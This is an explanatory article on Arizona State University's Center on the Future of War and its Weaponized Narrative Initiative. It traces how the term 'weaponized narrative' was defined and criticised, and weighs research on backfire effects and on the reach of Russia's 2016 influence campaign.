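# The ASU Center on the Future of War and the Weaponized Narrative Initiative

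## The center, the initiative and the people behind them

The Center on the Future of War was a partnership between Arizona State University (ASU) and New America, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Its members studied how war was changing and what the changes meant for law, politics and society. In 2017 two ASU professors, Braden Allenby and Joel Garreau, set up the Weaponized Narrative Initiative within the center. "Weaponized narrative" was their own term for using stories to undermine an adversary's institutions, identity and will by creating confusion and division. Allenby and Garreau no longer direct the work. A project of nearly the same name continues at ASU under the Future Security Initiative, which appears to have replaced the center.

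### The Center on the Future of War

ASU and New America announced a joint Future of War project in September 2014, according to *ASU partners with New America to create Future of War project* (2014) in The State Press, ASU's student newspaper. New America staffed the project from Washington, while a new center guided it on ASU's side. ASU News' *Center on the Future of War hones focus with new administration* (2017) also dates the center's formation to 2014. Peter Bergen and Daniel Rothenberg led both the project and the center. Bergen, a CNN analyst and a vice president of New America, had written best-selling books about al-Qaeda. Rothenberg taught at ASU and had edited a book on drone warfare with Bergen.

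The center was more of a network than an institute. In March 2017 it had more than 100 affiliated faculty at ASU and about three dozen security experts at New America, most of whom had other jobs. ASU News' *ASU partners with New America on Future of War* lists Allenby on the founding team, along with a professor of religious studies and David Kilcullen, a former adviser on counterinsurgency in Iraq.

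Each year the partners held a Future of War Conference in Washington. The first took place on February 24 and 25, 2015, according to ASU News' *ASU-led conference underscores the changing nature of war* and the conference program from New America and Arizona State University (2015). The 2016 conference drew more than 400 people, and over 11,000 watched online. For 2017 the organizers scheduled the chiefs of staff of the US Army and Air Force to appear, along with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The initiative therefore had an audience of senior officials from its first months, which few university projects on propaganda could have expected.

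Most of the center's research was on subjects other than stories or media. ASU and New America had worked on drones since 2010, before the center existed, and they kept public databases of US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. Another project relied on fieldwork in the Middle East to study proxy war, in which states and other sponsors fight through local armed groups. A third project, in which Allenby also took part, studied moral injury, the lasting ethical harm that the experience of war does to soldiers and civilians.

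The Center on the Future of War's *Research* page from about 2019 lists six projects, including the Weaponized Narrative Initiative. A version from about 2022 lists eleven, among them a daily news brief on the coronavirus and a study of how to prevent war in space. According to the earlier page, the Carnegie Corporation and the Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the proxy-war research, and the National Endowment for the Humanities supported the work on moral injury. The page lists no outside funder for the initiative.

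### January 2017

Allenby and Garreau introduced their term "weaponized narrative" to readers of Defense One, a US defense news site, in *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace* on January 3, 2017. At the time, the CIA and Congress were examining Russian meddling in the 2016 presidential election, and lawmakers were about to authorize $160 million to counter Russian "fake news" and disinformation (false information spread knowingly to cause harm).

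Much of what the investigators examined was influence operations, which are organized and often covert efforts to change what a population believes or does. Peterson's *Weaponized Narrative* (2018), a master's thesis by a US Air Force major, includes an example. Russian operators used Facebook to bring two opposed groups, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, to the same protest site in Houston. The operators needed the groups to face each other in the street, but did not need either side to win.

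Computational propaganda is a narrower term for the use of automated accounts, algorithms and personal data to spread political messages. Someone who controls a botnet, a large set of automated accounts, can repeat a sponsor's message until it looks like the spontaneous opinion of thousands of ordinary people. An influence operation may rely heavily on such tools, or it may use none of them, as when someone leaks stolen emails at a well-chosen moment.

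In the Defense One article, Allenby and Garreau looked beyond the American election and counted Brexit, Ukraine, the Baltic states and NATO among the targets. They wrote of "known or suspected" Russian involvement in all of these campaigns without saying which cases were known and which were suspected. The article was an opinion piece, published while the inquiries were under way, and it contained no measurement of what any campaign had achieved. In the last paragraph, they urged Americans to understand weaponized narrative, to defend against it, and "to put it to our own uses."

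### Allenby, Garreau and their initiative

Both founders came from outside the study of propaganda. Allenby was a professor of civil, environmental and sustainable engineering who also held a post in engineering and ethics, and had founded a consortium on emerging technologies and military operations. His recent book was *The Rightful Place of Science: Future Conflict and Emerging Technologies*. Garreau taught law, culture and values at ASU's law school after a long career as a reporter at the Washington Post. Allenby's background shows in the texts, which describe societies as systems that process information and discuss what happens when the load on them rises.

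It is unclear exactly when the initiative began. *Narrative cyberspace and the 21st century art of war* (2017), an article in the defense trade publication C4ISRNET, called Allenby and Garreau the initiative's co-directors on January 22, less than three weeks after the Defense One piece. ASU News did not announce the launch until April, when it described them as still teaming up to establish the initiative. The name may have come before the organization.

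The initiative had a research directorate and an operations directorate. Garreau explained the thinking in a September 2017 ASU News interview, *The dangers of weaponized narratives*: the initiative had to "figure out what is coming at us" and then quickly do something about it. For this, Garreau wanted Washington policy specialists, military people and authors as well as academics. The faculty who joined included several Marine Corps and Air Force veterans with experience in intelligence work.

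The initiative also used its website to invite the public to send in examples of possible attacks, contribute their own writing or join either directorate. LittleSis, a site that tracks ties among powerful people and organizations, holds a copy of the text. For the operations directorate, the initiative sought ideas on defending against weaponized narrative and on "how it can be utilized." The website and the Defense One article thus went beyond ASU's announcement, which mentioned only countering such narratives.

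Cyndi Coon served as producing director. Others at ASU besides Allenby and Garreau also worked on the subject. The initiative worked with colleagues at the university's Center for Strategic Communication (CSC), whose *People* page lists Steve Corman of the school of human communication as director. The same page lists the interim director of another ASU unit, the Center on Narrative, Disinformation, and Strategic Influence.

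### What the initiative published

The main items, in order, were these:

- January 2017: the Defense One article, which introduced the term.
- March 2017: *Weaponized Narrative: The New Battlespace*, a report that Allenby and Garreau edited.
- June 2017: Allenby's *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative* (2017), which defines the term and argues that the danger is new.
- Summer 2017: *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a shorter and somewhat different version of the white paper, also by Allenby.
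- By mid-2018: a podcast, which Garreau and Allenby opened with an episode titled "What Is Weaponized Narrative?"
- 2019: a workshop on the future of weaponized narrative at ASU's Threatcasting Lab, where groups write stories about threats ten years ahead and then work back to warning signs and countermeasures. Its report was the Threatcasting Lab's *Information Disorder Machines*.

Later documents record little about the March 2017 report beyond its editors, date and publisher. The center handed out copies at that year's conference, on March 21. The program, New America and Arizona State University's *Future of War Conference '17* (2017), listed "the weaponization of social media" among the day's topics, along with military innovation and relations with Russia and China. Allenby gave a presentation there, and the audience included officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and the White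 House.

The initiative's website also carried work by other people. In September 2017, Matt Chessen contributed a paper on how artificial intelligence would strengthen computational propaganda, a theme revisited at the 2019 workshop. In *Nine Links in the Chain*, a July 2017 essay from The Strategy Bridge, the Air Force intelligence officer Jon Herrmann compared weaponized narrative with weaponized anthrax, since in both cases someone has engineered a naturally occurring thing to spread faster and do more harm.

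According to the center's research page, journalists and political analysts around the world picked up the term. Some of the clearest early uptake was in military circles, first in Herrmann's essay and then in Peterson's thesis, which proposed a shorter definition and recommended the term for the American military vocabulary. Peterson was not a wholly independent judge, because Jeffrey Kubiak of ASU, whom Peterson thanks in the thesis, passed on feedback from the initiative's leaders during the writing. The term has since moved into academic psychology, where Wood's *Weaponized narratives* (2026), in the journal *Media, War & Conflict*, offers a four-stage model of how such stories gain influence.

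### The Future Security Initiative

ASU and New America launched the Future Security Initiative (FSI) in the fall of 2023. Bergen and Rothenberg co-direct it, and it has the same partners as the center had. The best evidence that it is the center's continuation is the numbering of its annual forum. The Future Security Initiative's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) mentions a "Tenth Annual Future Security Forum," although the FSI was then about a year old. If the tenth yearly meeting was in 2024, the first was in 2015, the year of the first Future of War Conference. The center's later research page is also on the FSI's website, and ASU News' *Center on the Future of War* page carries news about the FSI. None of this is a formal announcement that the FSI replaced the center, but it is hard to explain any other way.

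The new body is broader than the old one. Its leaders define security in terms of human well-being. By the end of 2025 it had 60 faculty, fellows and staff, a master's program with around 200 students, and a new center for students interested in intelligence careers. In 2024 it also took over managing Small Wars Journal, an online publication on irregular conflict. Kubiak, Peterson's contact at the initiative, now directs the FSI's education programs.

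The Future Security Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a Weaponized Narrative Project under Ajit Maan, a professor of practice whose name the report spells "Mann." According to the report, the project builds on the effort that Allenby and Garreau launched, and both remain affiliates. The project examines how adversaries use narratives to undermine "U.S. and global security," and it develops policies to counter those narratives and make societies more resilient. This is close to the original aim, though the emphasis has shifted a little from warning of a new kind of war to preparing for one that the project takes as given.

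Maan published five articles in 2025, all in Homeland Security Today, a trade publication. Their subjects included narrative threats, US readiness for weaponized narratives, and whether the German party AfD (Alternative for Germany) is an extremist group. The AfD is a surprising subject because it is a domestic party competing for German votes, and Allenby and Garreau had mainly foreign adversaries in mind. Maan's standing in military circles has also grown. Homeland Security Today named Maan one of its "Trailblazers" for 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *narrative warfare* page, and Maan became president of the Military Writers Guild in January 2026, according to the journal's *conflict narrative* page. The spring 2026 issue of the security journal PRISM (2026) lists Maan among its editorial advisors.

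Robert Schmidle, also a professor of practice, leads a separate but related FSI study of Chinese cognitive warfare, which Schmidle's team understands as an attack on how people perceive information rather than on the information itself. If that is right, technical defenses such as protecting networks or filtering content may not address the damage, which is to trust and coordination among the people who receive the messages. Schmidle briefed staff of two US Senate committees on the subject in July 2025.

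The funding for these efforts comes from separate sources. The Smith Richardson Foundation and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range strategic analysis, have supported Schmidle's study. A much larger contract, worth $24.1 million over five years, supports the Irregular Warfare Center, a Defense Department body. Another ASU unit, the Global Security Initiative, administers the contract, and Jan "Ken" Gleiman, an FSI professor, directs the work. Information operations and disinformation are only one of its eight themes, which also include economic statecraft and the use of law as a weapon.

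That contract accounts for about 85 percent of the $28.5 million in new funding that the FSI reported for 2024. The rest went to a human rights project in Iraq, a program to train intelligence professionals and a study of Iranian proxies. None of the four awards was for the narrative project, and the 2025 report's entry on Maan's work lists no funder. ASU researchers can apply for money under the Irregular Warfare Center contract, and FSI faculty and fellows directed 8 of the 19 studies it funded in 2025, so some of the money could go to work on narrative. But the $24.1 million does not show how much ASU spends on the subject. Judging by the annual reports, its narrative work is a small program with one director and a handful of articles a year.

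## What "weaponized narrative" means and how it differs from propaganda

Three versions of Allenby and Garreau's definition of weaponized narrative appeared between January and the summer of 2017. The versions differ on which tools count and on what the attacker wants to damage, and Allenby did not say whose stories fall outside the term until the last one.

### Three versions of the definition

In the Defense One article, Allenby and Garreau wrote that weaponized narrative seeks "to undermine an opponent's civilization, identity, and will." The attacker does this by producing complexity, confusion and "political and social schisms." Their definition named no particular technology and did not require the stories to be false. In April, the university's news service, then called ASU Now (2017), reported that the definition was still a work in progress and wrote of distorted information and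 "false narratives."

In the June white paper, Allenby redefined weaponized narrative as the use of disinformation, fake news, social media and other information technologies to create stories intended to subvert an adversary. Allenby had added the tools to the definition and institutions to the targets. The definition was "deliberately general," Allenby wrote, because the science, technology and politics were all changing quickly.

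In the summer essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Allenby took disinformation, fake news and social media back out of the definition and listed them among the earlier practices on which weaponized narrative builds. He kept only a general reference to information and communication technologies. He also dropped "will" from the targets, but he probably hadn't changed his mind about it, because the word appears in the website text that LittleSis copied and in the abstract of the Threatcasting Lab's 2019 report.

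Allenby used "narrative" to mean a story that gives people an identity. In Allenby's example, Pepsi's advertising told young Americans that they belonged to the "Pepsi Generation," selling them an image of themselves along with the cola. A weaponized narrative exploits the same attachment to an identity. Someone who believes one false report may drop it after reading a correction, but someone whose sense of belonging depends on a story has a reason to defend it. Allenby expected such stories to grow stronger when facts contradicted them.

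### Tactical use, strategic use and two exclusions

A state can use weaponized narrative tactically or strategically. Allenby's example of tactical use was Ukraine, where Russian stories accompanied an invasion. He told Williams (2017) that such stories cost far less than a conventional attack and gave other countries no grounds for a military response under the UN Charter. Russia combined the stories with insurgency and "little green men," the popular name for suspected Russian troops. Allenby thought the invasion of Crimea had clearly been effective, but that it was too early to call it a strategic success.

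The strategic example was Russia's long-term interference in American and European elections, which aimed to leave rival states too weak and divided to obstruct Russian plans. Strategic use doesn't require an invasion to follow or a particular candidate to win. Allenby supposed that Russia had not expected to get Donald Trump elected and would have counted any damage to America's moral authority as a victory. Allenby also used "tactical" in a second sense, for individual tools such as troll farms, whose staff stir up arguments online. A leak of stolen emails can therefore be a tactical tool in a strategic campaign.

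Only Allenby's Issues essay excludes some kinds of stories from the definition. It leaves out commercial stories and others with no geopolitical purpose, so the Pepsi advertisement does not count, although an attacker may borrow its methods. It also leaves out stories that are meant for a domestic audience and help someone gain or keep power, such as the "Big Lie" of Nazi and Soviet propaganda and the tales of Mother Russia that support Vladimir Putin.

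The domestic exclusion reversed part of the Defense One article, in which Allenby and Garreau had written that "soft authoritarianism", where rulers manage their own citizens through stories rather than force, also depended on weaponized narrative. Their historical example was the Great Chain of Being, the Church's picture of a fixed order in which everyone had a place, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe for centuries. The exclusion made the concept more coherent, because a story that keeps the peace is nearly the opposite of one that splits a society, but it also left out much of what authoritarian governments do with stories.

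### Peterson's shorter definition

In the 2018 Air Force thesis, Peterson divided the white paper's definition into medium, method and intent. The medium is whatever carries the story, from radio and songs to social media posts. The method is to create or widen divisions, and the intent is to subvert the adversary. These parts match the means, ways and ends in a model of strategy by Art Lykke, a professor at the Army War College. Peterson therefore treated weaponized narrative as a strategy that might take decades to succeed, rather than as a single technique.

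Peterson objected that naming fake news and social media would date the definition, since platforms change quickly. Any list also raises the question of why it includes some tools and not others. The objection was fair to the white paper, but Allenby had already removed the named tools from the definition in the Issues essay. Peterson quoted that essay but criticized the older wording.

In Peterson's version, weaponized narrative is story-based communication used "to foment political and social schisms," with the intent of subverting an adversary's institutions, identities or will. It drops the earlier definition's references to complexity, confusion, civilization and technology. An analyst can apply this version more easily, by asking what carried the story, which division it widened and what the sender wanted. Only the last question requires guessing at intent. Peterson conceded that a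 judgment about intent is not a fact, and inferred Russia's intent from its actions, statements by Russian officials and American intelligence assessments.

### Comparison with older terms

Peterson compared weaponized narrative with ten existing terms on seven points, including audience, time scale and objective. The table below covers the four terms readers are most likely to confuse with it. The table uses the definitions Peterson collected, mostly from US military manuals.

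| Term | Audience | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Any group | To influence opinions, emotions or behavior for the sponsor's benefit |
| Disinformation | Anyone | To deceive |
| Psychological operations | Foreign governments, groups and individuals | To influence emotions and reasoning, and through them behavior |
| Military deception | An adversary's military decision-makers | To make them act, or fail to act, in a way that helps a mission |
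| Weaponized narrative | An adversary's population | To divide the society and subvert its institutions, identity or will |

Military deception is the easiest to distinguish from weaponized narrative because it targets a few commanders and seeks a particular mistake, such as sending troops to the wrong place. Psychological operations reach wider audiences, but they can succeed without dividing a country, as when a leaflet persuades soldiers to surrender. Disinformation is a kind of content that a weaponized narrative may include, though such a narrative may also consist entirely of true statements.

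Propaganda is harder to separate from weaponized narrative. The American military definition covers any biased communication that benefits its sponsor, and a state can benefit from dividing a rival. Weaponized narrative is therefore a type of propaganda with a particular purpose. Allenby came close to this view in April 2017, when he told ASU Now that one could call it "Propaganda 3.0" and that the strategy itself was not new. Arizona Humanities, in a notice for one of his talks, called it "the latest term for information warfare."

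Garreau saw a much larger difference. In the September interview with ASU News, he compared airdropped leaflets to hand grenades and weaponized narrative to weapons of mass destruction, because the volume, speed and variety of information had grown so much. Herrmann's essay in The Strategy Bridge lists six features that supposedly set weaponized narrative apart from propaganda, including global reach, speed, the huge number of possible senders and better knowledge of how to exploit mental biases. Peterson borrowed the list but observed that it also applies to most of the older terms. Speed and scale may make all these activities more dangerous, but they don't distinguish one from another, because a psychological operation also travels faster online.

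The remaining difference is intent, which does separate weaponized narrative from psychological operations and military deception. But Peterson's ten terms do not include active measures, the KGB's name for its covert political warfare. Elsewhere in the thesis, Peterson quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, who described their goal as driving wedges into Western alliances, sowing discord and weakening the United States. Peterson's examples of Soviet practice include a story that the CIA had developed HIV, and forged Ku Klux Klan letters meant to scare Africans and Asians away from the 1984 Olympics. Both fit Peterson's definition of weaponized narrative.

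Allenby could point to new technology as the difference between weaponized narrative and the KGB's active measures. Peterson removed technology from the definition, which made it last longer but gave up the main distinction. The newer term does not name a new kind of hostile intent, but it still has some advantages. It applies to any country and covers only stories, while active measures also included front organizations and agents of influence.

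### Hard cases

"Novorossiya," or New Russia, is a name for parts of Ukraine that presents them as belonging to a greater Russia. In the white paper, Allenby treated it as one of the internal narratives that kept Putin popular. In the Issues essay, he gave it two purposes: easing the invasion of Ukraine and telling Russians that their country was a great power again. It was a weaponized narrative only when used for the first purpose. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that the definition classifies uses of a story rather than the story itself. The same broadcast could be a weaponized narrative in Donetsk but not in Moscow, so its transcript alone would not be enough to classify it.

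Genuine emails are a different problem because they need not contain anything false. Allenby listed the "timed and selective release" of stolen documents among the tools of weaponized narrative, and Peterson also allowed that the stories could be true. Emails become a story when someone chooses which messages to publish, and when, so that together they suggest a corrupt party or a rigged contest. The case fits the definition on those terms, but journalists also select and time the leaks they publish, so the difference has to be the purpose. The release was ordinary election meddling if Russia mainly wanted a friendlier president, and weaponized narrative if it wanted Americans to distrust their elections, though it may well have wanted both.

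The alt-right, a loose far-right movement, fits the definition badly. The initiative's website named its rise in the United States and Europe as a sign that "political movements have caught on" to weaponized narrative. Yet the American alt-right spoke mostly to other Americans, whom the Issues essay seems to rule out as an audience. Even if that exclusion covers only people who already hold power, Allenby also excluded stories with no geopolitical purpose. In the same essay, he described the alt-right as an audience for Russian stories, citing white supremacist protesters in Charlottesville who chanted "Russia is our friend!" The website evidently used the term more loosely than the essay allows.

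Other writers have dropped the domestic exclusion. In *From Anti-Vaxxer Moms to Militia Men*, a Brookings Institution paper, Dawson and Weinberg (2021) argue that domestic as well as foreign groups weaponize narratives to deepen divisions and promote violence. They add that when both use the same themes, their effects probably cannot be separated. The exclusion may therefore be clear in theory but of little help in studying a real campaign.

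The Islamic State poses a smaller problem for the distinction between weaponized narrative and propaganda. The initiative's website called the group's weaponized narrative "highly effective," and the trade publication Federal Times also applied the term to the group. But much of the group's messaging aimed to recruit alienated young Muslims. Recruitment offers people a cause and a place in it, which is closer to traditional propaganda than to sowing confusion.

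American counter-narratives matter because Allenby and Garreau wanted the United States to use weaponized narrative too. Allenby's white paper proposed supporting satirical comics in Eastern Europe and the Balkans that would ridicule Putin and damage his strongman image. The comics would attack an adversary through stories, although it is doubtful that they would divide Russian society. If they did so by design, they would fully meet the definition of weaponized narrative, which does not exempt democracies. A true rebuttal of a Russian claim would not qualify, nor would a new patriotic story for Americans, because the exclusion covers them.

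As used here, "weaponized narrative" can apply to any side, unlike the military definition of propaganda that Peterson quotes, which covers only communication by an "adversary." Peterson still opposed American use of weaponized narrative, arguing that a democracy that retaliated in kind would betray its values and lose legitimacy abroad. That objection may weaken as a conflict approaches total war, according to a footnote.

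### Objections to the word "weaponized"

"Weaponize" began as military jargon in the 1950s. By 2015 political writers were using it for almost any means of gaining an advantage. The Christian Science Monitor's *How candidates 'weaponize' Campaign 2016*, for example, applies it to campaign contributions and fact-checking columns. The Columbia Journalism Review found "weaponization" and related words nearly 1,000 times in the Nexis news database for the month before the 2017 presidential transition, compared with barely 300 a year earlier. According to the GDELT Project's *How The Term "Weaponization" Has Risen On Television News*, use on television began to climb in late 2016 and rose sharply in 2023.

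In *If Everything Can Be ‘Weaponized,’ What Should We Fear?*, a New York Times Magazine essay, Herrman (2017) criticized the habit of calling things "weaponized" and used the Defense One article as one example. Journalists had recently applied the word to Twitter, the dollar, safe spaces and "merry Christmas." Herrman argued that such language hides real threats among imaginary ones and makes violence look like self-defense. Herrman was a little unfair to Allenby and Garreau, who had not asserted that Russia "controlled" the election but had written about what would follow *if* an adversary could control one. The initiative kept a copy of the essay on its website.

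Peterson agreed that overuse had diluted the word and replied that writers should reserve it for serious discussion of war and conflict. The rule is sensible, but the initiative did not follow it very strictly, since its website listed "even the Pope" among recent targets. The rule also does not answer Herrman's other complaint, that talk of weapons everywhere helps people who have real ones. Even a strict definition of weaponized narrative describes speech as an attack, and an attack seems to call for a forceful response.

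Domestic critics of a government have the most to fear from this label. Herrman noticed that people apply "weaponized" to both the state and those who challenge it. In Defense One, Allenby and Garreau included the growth of far-right and far-left communities among the campaigns they linked to Russia. In the white paper, Allenby suggested exposing the "fellow travelers and useful idiots" whom Russia funded around the world, and identifying the domestic causes that foreign bots supported. It is fair to question an organization about taking Russian money, but a movement cannot control whether bots support it. Russian accounts exploited the American debate over police violence, and Peterson cites Representative Cedric Richmond's worry that this creates resentment toward young people who campaign for racial equality.

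Allenby's texts do give dissenters some protection. Under the domestic exclusion, citizens who argue with other citizens are not using weaponized narrative, however angry they are. Allenby also wrote that troll factories mostly exploit existing tensions and rarely create them, so a grievance can be genuine even when Russia exploits it. But an official who wants to discredit a protest can ignore both points, and if Dawson and Weinberg are right, it will be hard to prove the official wrong.

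An example from China shows how a government might do this. In both the white paper and the essay, Allenby quotes a 2013 Chinese document that describes the promotion of Western "universal values" as an attempt to weaken the Communist Party's theoretical foundations. He cites it as evidence that other powers reject those values. The document's description is also very close to an accusation of weaponized narrative, and the Party could make the same accusation against a Chinese citizen who argues for constitutional government.

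### Who coined the term

Allenby says in a footnote to the white paper that the Defense One article introduced the term, and Peterson repeats the claim. No earlier use of the exact phrase has turned up, but it is simple enough that someone may well have used it before.

The idea is older than the Defense One article. The journalists Pomerantsev and Weiss wrote of the Kremlin's "weaponization of information, culture and money" in *The Menace of Unreality*, which they presented more than two years earlier, on November 13, 2014, according to the National Endowment for Democracy. They argued that Russian disinformation aimed to confuse rather than persuade, and that the Kremlin supported far-left and far-right movements at the same time to deepen divisions. *Information at War*, a 2015 report from the Legatum Institute in London, likewise defined "weaponised information" as a means to "divide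 and conquer, distract and dismay."

Allenby knew at least some of this work, since the white paper recommends a 2014 book by Pomerantsev. Allenby and Garreau added an emphasis on stories and identity. Pomerantsev and Weiss had described the methods of one government, while Allenby and Garreau offered a definition that applied to any attacker. They probably deserve credit for the name, but not for discovering that a state could use information to confuse and divide its rivals.

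## The argument that democracies are especially vulnerable

In the June 2017 white paper and the summer essay, Allenby argued that weaponized narrative threatens democracies more than older propaganda did, and the United States most of all. The argument has five premises:

1. Information overload drives people to simple stories that secure their identity.
2. Those stories grow stronger when facts contradict them.
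3. Adversaries can cheaply deepen a society's divisions without provoking an armed response.
4. The causes of the problem are lasting.
5. The United States is uniquely exposed, because its founders built it on Enlightenment ideas of reason and individual judgment.

Allenby concluded in Issues in Science and Technology that the challenge may be "to the very survival of the post-World War II Western world order" if voters are drifting away from the dominant national stories, and if that drift lets outsiders manipulate governments in ways that laws and institutions do not cover.

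### Overload and simple stories

According to the white paper, people make sense of the world through stories, mostly without noticing. When life changes too quickly, the old stories stop working and people adopt new ones that are simple and strong. The new stories are usually religious or culturally conservative, because faith does not depend on facts and because modern life unsettled people to begin with. Allenby's examples are a Bedouin teenager newly arrived in Cairo and an older, traditional American in the rural South with no college education.

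As evidence of overload, Allenby cited a marketing writer's figures for 2014. Every minute, Facebook users shared nearly 2.5 million items and YouTube users uploaded 72 hours of video. These figures measure total output, which can grow without any one person seeing more. Neither text cites a study linking the amount of information people face to their attraction to fundamentalism or nationalism.

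Paul Wood's 2026 model of story-based influence supports the part about identity. In its four stages, a person becomes absorbed in a story, identifies with a group in it, responds emotionally and behaves differently. Wood built the model from existing psychological theories and applied it to Russia's 2014 operations in Crimea, which illustrates the stages but does not test them. Overload is not one of the stages, and it may hinder the first, because an overloaded reader has little attention to give a story.

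The evidence better supports a more modest version of the premise, that hurried people who see the same falsehood several times are easier to mislead. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2021), reviews experiments in which people who took time to deliberate believed fewer false headlines than people who answered at once. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association by van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), reports that people find repeated claims more believable even when the claims contradict what they already know, with the largest increases in the first few exposures. These findings do not establish that such people flee into fundamentalism.

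### Whether facts make false stories stronger

Allenby and Garreau first wrote that accepting a weaponized narrative "inoculates" people against inconvenient facts. The white paper's claim that facts make such stories stronger goes further, because it implies that corrections help the attacker instead of merely failing.

Psychologists call the stronger claim the backfire effect. It became famous through a 2010 article by Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who ran five experiments with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some versions included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, for example, became more convinced that troops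 had found them.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for it on 52 issues polarized enough that it should have appeared. The final version of their paper covers five experiments with more than 10,100 people, and no correction backfired. They posted the first version in August 2016, ten months before the white paper. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023), Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried and failed to reproduce an earlier finding of backfire on vaccines. Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice," and van der Linden and colleagues call them "fairly rare."

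False beliefs do survive, however. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, then fell back to its old level by 2012. Nyhan's main explanation is that corrections reach few people and lose their effect over time, while politicians and media outlets keep repeating the false claim to people who trust them. Of the Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3 percent also read the fact-check.

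The best defense of Allenby is that these experiments test single claims, while he was writing about whole stories. Someone can accept a correction and keep the story by changing who is to blame, and Nyhan cites studies in which people did this. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026) reviews research showing that corrections also work less well when the falsehood fits what someone already believes. These findings are good evidence for the January article's claim of resistance, but not for the white paper's claim that stories gain strength. Foreign attackers also become less central, since the people who keep a false story alive are often the country's own politicians and broadcasters.

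### Cheap attacks and the 2016 campaign

The claim that such attacks are cheap and carry little risk of war is plausible. Allenby added in the essay that they favor the attacker, who does not need a coherent story and only has to cast doubt on existing ones. Iran's "Storm-2035" campaign used news and social media sites to try to influence a US election, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so states much poorer than the United States can afford the method. But a government's decision to run a campaign shows only that it thinks the campaign is worth the money.

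*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed test of what the 2016 Russian campaign achieved on Twitter. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in several waves from April 2016 until just before the election, and asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and used Twitter's own lists to identify those from the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm.

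By their estimate, about 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the election. But in the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed carried only about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favored Trump.

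Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after the exposure on ideology and eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China. People who had received more Russian posts did not move toward Trump's positions or come to see the two candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships were close to zero, averaging about 0.05 standard deviations for issue positions and 0.06 for perceived polarization. For the vote, they estimated a loss for Trump of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The upper end is about the size of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, though Clinton would also have needed other states where Trump won by more.

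The study weakens Allenby's argument but does not refute it. His argument is mainly about damage such as distrust of elections or hostility between neighbors, while the study measured polarization as the distance people saw between Trump and Clinton. The researchers could see which posts were in a feed but not which ones the user read, and the posts were not assigned at random. They also did not examine Facebook or the leaked emails.

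Eady and colleagues also raise the possibility that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. In a March 2018 poll that Nyhan cites, 66 percent of Democrats endorsed the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies. If beliefs like this undermine trust in elections, exaggerated warnings about Russian influence help Russia. The initiative's warnings were open to this objection, especially the January article's statement that Russian narratives were "now destabilizing" the US election process.

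Newer evidence on misinformation in general is similar. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that misinformation has large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. They also describe a study more favorable to Allenby, which compared foreign disinformation on social media with vaccination rates in 166 countries. A one-point rise on a five-point disinformation scale was associated with a drop of about two percentage points in vaccination. This is a correlation, but a drop of that size would matter to public health.

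### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Allenby's evidence that Russia had adopted a new kind of warfare included a 2013 article by General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff. Gerasimov wrote that "the very 'rules of war' have changed" and that nonmilitary means were often more effective than weapons. The white paper cites a translation on the blog of Mark Galeotti, an expert on Russia who coined the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" in the same post.

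In March 2018, nine months after the white paper, Galeotti (2018) apologized in *Foreign Policy* for the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine." He wrote that he had wanted "a snappy title" and that the doctrine "doesn't exist." He had already warned readers in the original post that the term was a placeholder and that Gerasimov's ideas were not a doctrine.

The retraction does little to weaken the white paper, because Allenby quoted Gerasimov's words and did not use the label in the text. A bigger problem is that, according to the Internet Governance Project, Gerasimov was describing what he took to be American activity in Libya and the Arab Spring. In *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"* (2019), Fridman also argues that Gerasimov was calling for more investment in the army because Russian politicians had come to believe they could win conflicts without it. Fridman quotes him as saying that the role of the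 armed forces "is not decreasing, but only growing." Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits that reading better than Allenby's. Russian interference in 2016 is well documented without Gerasimov, but his article is poor evidence that Russia had decided to prioritize narrative over military force.

### Lasting causes

The white paper lists eight long-term trends behind weaponized narrative, including advances in behavioral science, faster information technology, rising fundamentalism, the weakening of states and a growing habit of accepting only the science that suits one's side. Allenby thought none would reverse without "some sort of catastrophic global collapse." He inferred that the causes were deep because the symptoms were so widespread, citing Brexit, political turmoil in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and France, and religious conflict in Indonesia.

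The inference is weak. Several countries can be in trouble at once for reasons that later pass, and Allenby did not compare them with countries that had the same technology and stayed calm. He also treated events such as a referendum on leaving the European Union and religious violence in Indonesia as signs of a single process, though they may have little in common.

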